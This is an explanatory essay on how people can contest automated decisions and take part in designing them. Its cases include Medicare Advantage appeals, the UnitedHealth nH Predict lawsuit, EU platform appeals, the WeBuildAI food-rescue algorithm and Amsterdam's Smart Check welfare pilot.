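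People may also be unable to test the reasons they are given. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a loan applicant who is told that her credit history is insufficient. She understands the refusal but can't check how the lender assessed her history or whether it treated similar applicants the same way. Stewart proposes letting people rerun their own case with different inputs before they go to court. If the woman could set her recorded wages to zero, she would score at least 62 points, above the 50 she needs. That would prove that the wage figure decided her case, and her dismissal letter would prove that the figure was wrong.

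Stewart also examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the 120 that had ended, claimants with at least some access to the evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those with none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart, who coded the cases alone, says the gap almost certainly reflects selection. Claimants who could make a specific, testable claim about the system counted as having partial access, and they probably had stronger cases to begin with, so the gap doesn't show that access would help everyone as much.

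Even a good explanation of a decision may not help someone contest it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking recourse, in which the person accepts the decision as correct and wants to know what to change. Advice on how to qualify next time helps with recourse, but it is little use to someone who already qualifies and was wrongly rejected.

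A person who wants to challenge a decision also has to object in time. Americans refused a disability benefit by the Social Security Administration generally have 60 days to appeal, which is long enough for most people but perhaps not for someone in hospital. Other people have enough time but don't appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a survey by Myers West in which 245 social media users had chosen not to appeal. Some did not know how to, and some expected no reply.

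A person who objects to a decision needs someone who will look at new evidence. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process made it difficult for users to explain why they disagreed. Meta denies breaking the law.

Winning a challenge may not be enough either. The outcome may not bind the organisation, or the remedy may come too late. If the city pays the woman six months of benefit in arrears after she has lost her flat, correcting the error does not undo the harm. The city may also keep making the same mistake about other people, as the Australian department did during Robodebt.

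### How many errors appeals correct

The reach of an appeals system depends on how many people use it as well as on how well it treats them:

errors corrected = wrongful refusals × share appealed × share of those appeals that succeed

Suppose all 250 of the city's wrongful refusals take effect, 10% of the people affected appeal, and 60% of their appeals succeed. The city corrects 250 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 15 refusals, and 235 stand. If every appeal succeeded, the city would correct 25. Doubling the share of people who appeal would correct more, 30, even if the success rate stayed at 60%.

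The 10% is the product of the earlier steps. For example, 80% of the wrongly refused applicants might read the letter in time, half of those might understand it well enough to see the mistake, and a quarter of those might appeal. If a clearer letter helped three quarters of its readers see the mistake instead of half, 15% would appeal and the city would correct 22 or 23 refusals. Improving the letter might cost less than improving the tribunal.

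Offices usually publish a different success rate, the share of all appeals that succeed, including appeals by people they were right to refuse. Suppose the city refuses 2,500 people, 250 of them wrongly, and 25 of those 250 appeal and 15 win. If 75 correctly refused people also appeal and lose, the city publishes a rate of 15%. If none of them appeal, it publishes 60%, although 235 wrongful refusals stand in both cases.

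Appeals can have a high success rate even when nearly all of a system's errors go uncorrected, because people who throw away the decision letter never appeal. The rate may be high because people with clear proof are more likely to appeal, and because an office may give way at once when it can't defend a decision.

### Appeals in American health insurance

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that older Americans can choose instead of traditional Medicare, the public insurance programme. Both require advance approval for some treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy research organisation KFF, compares the two, although the last comparable appeal figures for traditional Medicare are from 2022.

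| | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Traditional Medicare, 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Requests denied | 4.1 million | 72,029 |
| Share of denials appealed | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded, at least partly | 80.7% | 28.7% |
| Share of all denials reversed | about 9% | about 2% |
| Did software make the original decision? | Not recorded | Not recorded |

Over 90% of the denials in each programme stood, although appeals succeeded nearly three times as often in one as in the other. Nobody knows how many of those denials were wrong. KFF warns that some reversed denials may have been reasonable when the insurer made them, because the first request lacked a document. But about 3.6 million denials in Medicare Advantage were never appealed. If only one in five of them would have been reversed on appeal, that is roughly 726,000 requests, nearly twice the 380,000 or so denials that appeals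 did reverse.

Some figures fit the idea that appeals tend to be stronger when fewer denials are appealed. In traditional Medicare, patients appealed 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals, while for ambulance transport they appealed 19.6% and won 26.3%. The insurers don't follow this pattern. Kaiser had both the smallest share of denials appealed, at 1.6%, and the lowest success rate, at 51%. Differences in treatments, paperwork and the insurers' procedures probably affect these rates too.

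In 2023, families brought a lawsuit against UnitedHealth that centres on whether software denies care. The software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with about six million others. The HEALTH CARE un-covered newsletter article *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* describes the lead case, that of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

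The complaint claims that patients win about 90% of appeals against such denials, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, leaving 9,982 denials in place. The "90% error rate" in many headlines applies only to the 20 appealed denials. The 0.2% figure is also doubtful, since the appeal rate KFF reports for Medicare Advantage as a whole is more than fifty times higher.

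NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool, told reporters that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, according to CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*. UnitedHealthcare says its medical directors make the coverage decisions. But HEALTH CARE un-covered describes internal documents that set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. If staff worked to that target, a doctor's signature would be weak evidence that anyone had examined the patient's needs.

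In February 2025 a federal judge let two claims against UnitedHealth proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that he found federal law barred most of the others. He was ruling on the company's request to dismiss the case, so he did not have to decide what role the software had played.

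UnitedHealth had argued that the plaintiffs should have completed the appeals process before suing. Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025) reports the plaintiffs' reply that nobody completes the process because the company approves any appeal that reaches the late stages. If that is true, patients who win their appeals lose the chance to have a court examine the AI-based denials, and a high success rate on appeal helps the denials continue.

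### Appeals against online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge what a platform does with their posts and accounts. They complain to the platform first and can then go to an independent dispute body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally.

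Services differ greatly in how often they reverse a decision after a complaint. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard's compilation of the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, finds that they reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. TikTok reversed 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%, while Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and published no outcomes. YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million of the platforms' 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", so complaining there carries some risk.

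These rates cover only removals that users complained about, not removals in general. Users whose posts plainly broke the rules have less reason to complain, so the reversal rate among complaints is likely to be higher than the error rate for all removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* estimates that about 1 in 10 removals on Facebook and Instagram worldwide was a mistake. Meta produced this estimate itself, but it has the advantage of not depending on who complained.

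TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and software made 94.1% of those removals without human review, Social Media Today reported. The Commission's and Maynard's reversal figures don't separate automated decisions from human ones, so they can't show which kind users overturn more often.

Hardly anyone goes on to an independent body. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in half a year, about one for every 3,000 complaints decided, and 85.5% of those with a decision went against the platform. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) suggests that platforms lose many disputes by default rather than through poor judgement. This dispute body made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, and in 72% of them it found for the user because the platform had not sent the content. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform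 59% of the time. Overall, users won 88% of their disputes.

A default win may also have little effect. The centre's decisions don't bind the platforms, and it doesn't get consistent information on whether platforms carry them out. People whose accounts had been suspended fared worst. They brought more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but the centre could review the content in fewer than 150, and it overturned the suspension in about a third of those.

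### Challenging the rule as well as the result

An official hearing an appeal normally checks whether the office applied its rules correctly to one person. That isn't enough if the rule itself is the problem. The city's software ranked the tax record above the woman's statement, as its programmers intended, so an official who checked only whether it had followed the procedure would find nothing wrong.

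Contestability is meant to cover the data, the rule and the model as well as the decision. However, *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) found that most responses to an Australian government discussion paper on AI ethics treated it as a form of appeal after the decision. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, argues that contestability has to be a requirement at every stage of a system's life. People may otherwise lack the information they need to object, and the human who eventually intervenes may bring biases of their own.

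Disputes over automated decisions often widen, whether or not anyone has planned for it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) studied a range of real challenges and found that they may begin with one unfair decision but typically grow to include the system's design and the conduct of the organisation behind it.

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) classifies rights to contest in two ways. A right can consist of precise rules, such as a reply within 30 days, or broad standards, such as a fair opportunity to be heard. It can also focus on procedure or give people substantive rights, which determine what they are entitled to. Precise rules are easier for an applicant to enforce without a lawyer, because anyone can check whether a deadline was missed. A broad standard can cover unfairness that nobody foresaw, but people have to argue about what counts as fair.

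Under American credit card law, a cardholder who disputes a charge in writing within 60 days of the bill doesn't have to pay the disputed amount while the card company investigates. This gives the company a reason to finish investigating. A benefit office could do the same by continuing to pay an existing claimant until it decides her objection, though it might then have to recover money from claimants who lose. This would help new applicants less, because they have no payments to continue.

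Alfrink and colleagues drew up a framework for designers, with five system features and six development practices. One feature is a way for people to request human review, and another is a set of tools that outsiders can use to examine the system as a whole. The framework also treats appeals as information for redesign. It synthesizes earlier writing, and *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) notes that nobody had validated it and that it gave practitioners few examples.

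The city could learn from appeals without much technology. Suppose its officials record why each appeal succeeded and find that 9 of the 15 involved wages from a job that had ended. If the same problem caused 150 of the 250 wrongful refusals, individual appeals would have corrected only nine of them. Officials could find many of the other 141 by searching the files for similar cases. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* makes the same point about government systems, where a challenge to one decision can uncover errors that affect many people.

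Appeals reveal only the errors that people notice and object to. If the software underestimated the rent of people who speak little of the city's language, and none of them appealed, the appeal records would show no problem. To find such errors, the city would also have to re-examine a random sample of refusals. If 250 of 2,500 refusals were wrongful, a sample of 200 should contain about 20 wrongful ones.

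### Complaints by groups

Some errors can't be detected from a single case. A 60-year-old whose job application fails can't tell from one rejection whether the software rejected her for her age or her experience. Stewart describes how the American employment discrimination agency obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, after a comparison of many applicants' results showed that its hiring software filtered out older people. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues more generally that lawsuits on behalf of a group can prove harms that appear only in group statistics, and can provide a remedy for the whole group.

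*Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) reports interviews about public-sector AI in which collective challenges came up as a more effective way to contest patterns of decisions, but one that EU law had not explored enough. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for the law to recognise group rights to contest AI systems. Such a right would let an association of unemployed people challenge the ranking of tax records directly, instead of waiting for a member who has a suitable case, has time to pursue it and is willing to be named.

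Members of a group may disagree about what they want, particularly if some would accept a quick payment and others want the rule changed. Their case can also take years. And a group complaint about outdated tax records wouldn't help the applicant whose file the city had mixed up with her neighbour's, since nobody else shares her problem.

### The burden on the person who objects

A serious objection to relying on appeals is that they shift the work of finding errors onto the people harmed by them, and that those with the least money, time or confidence are the least likely to appeal. One interviewee in *Two Means to an End Goal* said of the right to contest that people "cannot even exercise [it] properly without assistance". The Martin family, among the plaintiffs against UnitedHealth, say that the insurer repeatedly cut off rehabilitation for an 82-year-old man with a fractured back, and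 that the appeals exhausted him.

An average appeal rate can hide this. Suppose half of the city's 250 wrongly refused applicants are used to dealing with officials and 18% of them appeal, while only 2% of the other half do. The overall rate is still 10%, and if 60% of the appeals succeed, the city still corrects 15 refusals. But 13 or 14 of those corrections go to the first group and only one or two to the second, who may need the money more.

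The city also saves money on each wrongful refusal that nobody challenges, so it has little financial reason to make objecting easier. American lawmakers have proposed penalising health insurers whose denials are overturned too often on appeal, according to KFF. But an insurer could avoid the penalty by rejecting more appeals. A penalty based on an outside check of randomly chosen denials would be harder to avoid.

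One reply to the objection is to re-examine decisions without waiting for anyone to complain. If a second official reviewed all 2,500 refusals, caught 70% of the wrongful ones and mistakenly reversed 1% of the others, the city would correct 175 errors, compared with 15 through appeals, but would wrongly grant 22 or 23 benefits. At 20 minutes per case, the review would take about 833 hours. The 70% rate assumes that the official can telephone applicants and isn't limited to the software's data. Medicare Advantage has a limited version of this review. An insurer that upholds its own denial on appeal must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer, but the patient or someone acting for her has to make the first appeal.

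Representatives can take over some of the work of challenging a decision. Doctors can appeal for Medicare Advantage patients, and Uber's French drivers complained through a human rights organisation. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes from organisations as well as individuals, and attributes its busiest month partly to user groups. Someone who handles many cases learns which evidence works and may notice a pattern that no single applicant could see. But advice centres have queues too, and a lawyer whose fee depends on winning will prefer large claims to those for a few hundred euros in benefits.

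Kaminski and Urban argue for an individual right to contest decisions in addition to the regulation of whole systems. Re-examination and group complaints can reach people who would never object, while an individual right matters most to an applicant whose unusual problem no search of the files would find. For the woman with the outdated tax record, the quickest remedy might be to call a number on the refusal letter and reach an official who could read her dismissal letter and reverse the refusal that day.

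## Taking part in design and in the decision to stop a system

A telephone call might get the woman her money, but the software would still give tax records priority over what applicants say. To change that, applicants need influence over the system itself, which they have only if the city arranges for them to participate. Participation can range from reading an announcement to having the power to cancel the project.

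| Degree of participation | What participants can change | In the invented city |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Nothing directly | The city announces that software will recommend refusals |
| Being consulted | What the decision-makers know | Claimants warn that tax records are often out of date |
| Choosing among options | The result, within a list that somebody else drew up | Claimants choose which of two records the software should trust |
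| Sharing the decision | The result, if they can persuade enough others | Claimants hold half the seats on the committee that sets the rules |
| Holding a veto | Whether the plan goes ahead | The city can't start without the consent of a claimants' council |

Scales like this go back to 1969, when Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American government on citizen participation, described a ladder with eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials stage participation to win people over or calm them down. Arnstein called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because people may speak but nobody has to act on what they say. Citizens have real power only on the top three: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

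A higher rung of participation doesn't always bring more influence, because influence also depends on what is being decided. Half the votes on the wording of the refusal letter would help the woman less than a consultation that persuaded the city to check old tax records. A claimants' council with a veto could block the software, but it couldn't use the veto to make the city read dismissal letters.

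### Where most AI projects stand

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examined 80 research papers about AI systems designed with the help of participants. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, for instance how the system explains its outputs. Only eight let them influence the model, such as the facts it used or the threshold for a decision. Only eight involved them in order to shape the system's scope and purpose, and none of the 80 let them rule out using AI.

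The count of zero is partly due to how the papers were chosen. If residents had persuaded a city not to use AI, there might have been no AI project to write about. But Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors, who reported that participants could often discuss how to deploy a system but not whether to deploy it.

Contact with participants was usually brief. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 did so only once. Project leaders picked the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, and one interviewee described the method as "just talk to some of your friends". The researchers blamed short deadlines, uncertain funding and managers' performance targets. In the same year, Eric Corbett, Remi Denton and Sheena Erete applied Arnstein's ladder to public participation in AI and also concluded that such participation seldom gave the public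 much power.

A newer catalogue of 131 projects, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), found that community-led work, joint design and roles in governance were the most common forms of participation. It included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, and many of the 80 earlier projects might not have met that requirement. The searches were mainly in English and German, and most of the projects come from a few countries. The catalogue is good evidence that stronger forms of participation exist, but it can't show whether they have become more common.

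### A food charity's algorithm

One of the most ambitious projects took place at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops to organisations that feed people. A dispatcher chooses which organisation receives each donation. Choosing the nearest one saves the volunteer time, but the people who most need food may live further away.

In 2019 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published WeBuildAI, a method that let the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations design an algorithm for this choice. Each participant chose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received food. Software inferred from these choices how much weight the participant gave each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and then chose whether those rules or the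 inferred model represented them better.

The models then voted on behalf of the participants who built them. Each model ranked the possible recipients of every donation, and the researchers combined the rankings with the Borda count, a voting method from the eighteenth century. With three recipients, a model gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its last. The participants also proposed how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave 46% to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors.

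In this invented example, a baker offers bread that could go to a food pantry in a distant poor district, a shelter somewhat closer or a school nearby. Within each group, all the models give the same result.

| Group and share of the vote | Pantry | Shelter | School |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff, 46% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipient organisations, 24% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Volunteers, 19% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Donors, 11% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
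| Average with these shares | 1.40 | 1.11 | 0.49 |
| Average with equal shares | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The pantry comes first. The charity's system presented the highest-ranked recipients to the dispatcher with an explanation, and the dispatcher made the final choice.

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on past donations and compared the results with the charity staff's decisions. The algorithm favoured organisations in poorer areas with less access to food, without making volunteers drive noticeably further. Participants were confident that their models represented their beliefs and thought the new procedure was fairer. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in the staff's own decisions, which nobody had set out to investigate.

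These are promising results from a small group of participants. The comparison with past donations can't show who would have received the food, because a dispatcher can ignore the list and an organisation can turn a donation down. The effect of participation is also hard to separate from the effect of having any consistent algorithm. A programmer who had decided on their own to give more weight to poverty might have shifted the donations in the same direction.

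### What a vote leaves out

In the last row of the table, the four groups have equal shares and the shelter wins, although nobody has changed their mind about where the bread should go. Whoever sets the shares therefore has some of the power that the vote is supposed to hand over. At the charity, the participants set the shares, which is fairer than leaving it to the researchers, but somebody had already chosen the participants.

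The four groups did not include the people who ate the food. One academic who had worked on a ranking system for social welfare told Delgado and colleagues that the team had started with people it could easily contact and left out the groups it most wanted to benefit.

The method of counting also matters. Suppose the groups have equal shares and the school closes for the holidays. Staff and recipient organisations prefer the pantry to the shelter, while volunteers and donors prefer the shelter, so the vote is now a tie. The school could never have won, but its presence on the list had broken the tie between the other two. A different voting method would have different faults. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, the only way to combine rankings into a collective ranking that always respects unanimous preferences and compares any two options without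 regard to a third is to let one person decide everything.

Some views also can't be expressed as weights. A volunteer may think that the charity should press supermarkets to waste less, or that no organisation should go two months without a delivery, however far away it is. A model that only adds up points for distance and poverty can't represent either view. Delgado and colleagues point out that ranking methods assume people's wishes fall within the options experts have prepared. Advocates of deliberation add that people revise their opinions when they hear new facts and arguments, so a ranking collected beforehand may record opinions they would soon have changed.

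A model also keeps casting votes without further input from the person who built it. This is partly intentional, because volunteers can't vote on a hundred donations a day, each of which needs a decision within minutes. But a driver who built her model in summer may judge a 40-minute trip differently in January, and the system will keep counting her summer opinion unless somebody asks her again. The charity could deal with much of this by rebuilding the models every year and letting participants discuss results that surprised them.

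### Smart Check: the plan and the objections

Amsterdam tried participation where people's income was at stake, with software called Smart Check that selected welfare applicants for investigation. The city began designing it in 2019. Caseworkers already chose whom to investigate, and more than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Investigators could demand bank records or visit people at home, and payments could arrive late. The city hoped that the software would pick fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

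Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. City staff had trained it on the results of 3,400 past investigations, and a score above 0.56 meant an application needed a closer look. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, a public description of the system, says one enforcement officer would then check whether the case was worth investigating, a second would investigate it, and an employee of another department would decide on the benefit.

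The city consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, all of which approved. It also consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. The city ordinance that governed the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), entitled recipients to at least a third of its 15 seats. The city's executive had to expressly consider the council's advice but could reject it. The council had four weeks to answer a request and could extend that deadline once by four more, but late advice did not count.

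City employees presented the plan in the autumn of 2021. After two further meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. In its letter, the council argued that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm was disproportionate. Openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform linked to the city, reports that members also objected to treating age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control over the city's use of algorithms. The developers dropped age and some other variables but continued the project, and the council stopped taking part.

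### Smart Check: the tests and the pilot

The city then tested the model on about a year of earlier applications, without consequences for the applicants. Officials had decided that the system would be fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of applicants in every group. The model did not meet this standard. It was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

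An analysis of the city's figures by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, shows that whether the model counts as biased depends on how bias is defined. Of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, the original model flagged about 53, 18 of them wrongly. Of every 100 Dutch applicants, it flagged about 35, 14 of them wrongly. Non-Dutch applicants were therefore more likely to be investigated unnecessarily. But a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong (40%, compared with 33% for non-Dutch applicants). An official who judged bias by that share would have concluded that the same model was biased against the Dutch.

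Developers corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones, and they did the reverse for applicants who had not deserved it. The two groups were then wrongly flagged at almost the same rate. Full-time parents who had done nothing wrong were already more likely than other applicants to be flagged, and the correction widened that gap.

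The city had also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few deployers do. They were biased in another direction, wrongly selecting women and Dutch nationals more often than men and foreigners. After the correction, the model looked fairer than the caseworkers it would replace, and the city went ahead.

In the spring and summer of 2023, nearly 1,600 real applications went through Smart Check. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations rose, but an investigation's chance of finding something barely changed. The bias also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than foreigners.

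Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer wrong flags. This is hard to reconcile with the account from Lighthouse Reports, which is more convincing on the number of wrong flags because it draws on the pilot's detailed figures. But Lighthouse Reports also says that the model replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare with the model's. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations and would have been easy to fix.

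The reversed bias is harder to interpret, partly because the pilot was small. If half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, the gap would be 22%. Software that treated men and women alike would produce a gap at least that large in nearly one pilot out of five. The actual numbers may have been more conclusive, but Openresearch.amsterdam calls the city's bias analysis inconclusive, and the project's manager told reporters that the city could not say definitely that the system wasn't discriminating.

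### Who stopped Smart Check

The project team wanted about 12 more months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later said that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with such a biased algorithm, and that he would have deserved the criticism. The elected city council, which had first learned of the project in the month the pilot was due to start, accepted his decision in April 2024.

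The Participation Council's advice probably didn't decide the matter, because the city continued the project for 20 months after receiving it. The first bias test didn't end the project either, because the developers still had a correction to try. By November 2023 the corrected model had gone wrong again, this time with real applicants, and a politician would have had to defend it in public. Earlier that month, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights expert who advised the city, had also recommended stopping.

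If the pilot had shown equal treatment, Amsterdam would probably have kept the software whatever the Participation Council thought. The council had control over some of the facts the software used, but apparently not over whether the city used it. Its warning may have had an indirect effect, because continuing with a biased system is riskier for a politician when recipients' representatives have objected in writing. But the reasons Groot Wassink gave were about the bias itself.

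Stopping was fairly cheap. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000 on Smart Check and €35,000 on Deloitte, and it still had caseworkers who could do the job. But it went back to a procedure that it had found, in its own tests, to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, told reporters that the council had always said the old method was discriminatory too. Its members had wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and recipients' paperwork, but they could not discuss either subject in a consultation about an algorithm.

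In January 2024 Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check. A year later, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) set up a successor with six to twelve members, more help from city staff and six weeks to answer requests. The executive appoints the members and must weigh their advice, but can reject it. Former members of the old council can't join, which the city says gives other people a turn.

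### Workers and users of general AI models

Employees in some countries have more power over software than Amsterdam's benefit recipients had. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the elected works council to introduce technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. The works council can delay a system and bargain over its terms, but can't block it forever. Since 2021, the council has also had the right to an expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess AI.

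The right has gaps. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to let a works council stop employees from using ChatGPT, because they used private accounts and the employer couldn't see what they did there. Without monitoring, the works council had no say under this rule, even if the software would change people's jobs considerably.

Elsewhere, workers more often have a right to information or consultation. A Spanish law of 2021 requires companies to tell workers' representatives about the rules and parameters of algorithms that affect working conditions. Information by itself is a weak form of participation, but unions can use it in bargaining. Later that year, two unions reached an agreement with the delivery company Just Eat in Spain that included a joint committee on the company's algorithm. The EU's Platform Work Directive will require platforms to consult workers' representatives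 before introducing or substantially changing automated management systems. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country will normally have to pay for an expert to advise the representatives. The EU AI Act requires less of employers, who only have to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

Workers without such rights find other ways to influence a system. *Reducing organizational inequalities associated with algorithmic controls* (Li and Xiang, 2024) reviews research in which Uber drivers logged off frequently to avoid unwanted trips, and legal professionals manipulated the data they entered to get the risk score they wanted. These tactics give an individual some control, but they don't change the rule for anyone else, and the company may close the loophole.

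Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer reviewed the European evidence on co-determination in 2022. They found that giving workers seats on company boards or shop-floor representation mostly had no effect or a slightly positive one on wages, job security and company performance. This weakens both employers' argument that shared decisions harm companies badly and unions' argument that they transform working life. The findings may not apply to decisions about an algorithm that assigns shifts, where workers know things about the job that the programmers don't.

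Companies that build general AI models have also asked the public for input, mostly through consultation. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The model Anthropic trained on the results performed about as well as one trained on the company's own principles, and showed less social bias in one test. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in various countries how its models should behave, and compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out the models' intended behaviour. Participants mostly agreed with the document. OpenAI changed some of the passages they disagreed with, but decided itself which ones to change. Public influence on how a model is developed or trained still seems unusual. Mushkani found in 2026 that projects most often involved people in defining the problem,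 in evaluation and in governance, and less often in developing or training a model.

### Legitimacy without power

Critics fear that deployers use participation to make a system look legitimate. Mona Sloane and colleagues called this "participation-washing" in 2020, and distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Someone who labels images for a few cents each takes part in AI through work, but has no say in what the system is for. A company that described its labellers as participants in design would be claiming consent they had not given.

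Abeba Birhane and colleagues, in *Power to the People?* (2022), add that abstaining can be a form of participation. The Participation Council's withdrawal is a good example, because staying might have made it appear to endorse the final design. Withdrawing did not entirely prevent that impression. Openresearch.amsterdam concludes that citizen participation played a crucial role in developing Smart Check, although the city had rejected the council's main advice.

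Some researchers interviewed by Delgado and colleagues replied that any participation, even two hours of it, is better than none. They are right when the deployer would have built the system anyway. For example, Smart Check was probably better for applicants without age as a risk factor. They are wrong when a consultation helps a bad system win approval it would not otherwise have got, or when people object less because they feel heard, as the experiments on voice suggest they might. A deployer can reduce these risks by announcing beforehand what participants can change and publishing afterwards which advice it rejected and why.

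Participation also takes time, and those most affected by a system may have little to spare. If 15 council members each spent 20 hours on Smart Check, they gave the city 300 hours of work, and the city did not do what they asked. Benefit recipients also take a risk by criticising the office that pays them. Amsterdam gave members an expense allowance, and the ordinance required the city to ensure that membership never put them at a disadvantage. Paying people properly would be fairer, but the money may count as income and reduce a benefit. Representatives can do this work on behalf of others, as unions do, but after attending every meeting for years they may come to see matters more as the officials do.

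One complaint about participation is that the people who take part are rarely typical. Smart Check's manager thought the Participation Council would never have approved the system because the group was too emotional. The council's members may well have been more suspicious than most benefit recipients. But the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which recipients rejected AI in welfare decisions, and offering them a right of appeal increased their trust only slightly. The council's distrust was therefore not clearly unusual.

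Choosing participants at random avoids relying on activists or on the project leader's friends, but when a system affects a minority, few of the people chosen will be affected by it. About 35,000 of Amsterdam's more than 900,000 residents received welfare at the end of 2024, so a random panel of 100 residents would include about four recipients. The other 96 might have sensible views about fraud and taxes, but they would not face home visits from investigators. A city could draw half the panel from recipients and half from everyone else, and report the two groups' opinions separately. Children would still be excluded, although welfare decisions affect them as much as their parents.

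### Evidence on outcomes

The strongest evidence on the effects of participation comes from outside AI. In an experiment published in 2010, the economist Benjamin Olken randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose local development projects, such as roads or wells, either in meetings of representatives or by a direct vote of all villagers. Villagers who voted directly were much more satisfied with the result and more willing to contribute to the project, but both methods led to largely the same projects.

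Brazil is a more hopeful comparison. From 1989 onwards, many cities there let residents help decide how to spend part of the municipal budget. Sônia Gonçalves found in 2014 that these cities spent a larger share of their money on health and sanitation, and that infant mortality fell. However, cities chose whether to adopt the method, and well-run ones may have been more likely to do so. Residents were also dividing up money, which they could understand without training, and a new budget was set every year.

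Most evidence on participation in automated decisions comes from single cases and from studies that ask participants how they felt. A government planning to introduce the same benefit software in 40 offices could learn much more by picking 20 at random, giving a panel of recipients in each a vote on rules such as the ranking of tax records, and using the standard rules in the rest. An independent team would then re-examine a sample of refusals from every office. If the offices with panels wrongly refused 5% of eligible applicants and the others 8%, participation would have prevented three wrongful refusals per 100 eligible applicants, and the government could weigh that against the cost of the panels.

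Such an experiment would miss the systems that participants would have stopped. These are hard to count, because a plan that residents defeat early may leave no record except the minutes of a meeting. Mushkani's catalogue often lacks end dates for projects, and many of its entries have no independent confirmation. Even Smart Check's entry in the public Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, is misleading on this point. It marks the system as out of use but still lists as advantages that it treats groups more equally than caseworkers do and selects applications better.

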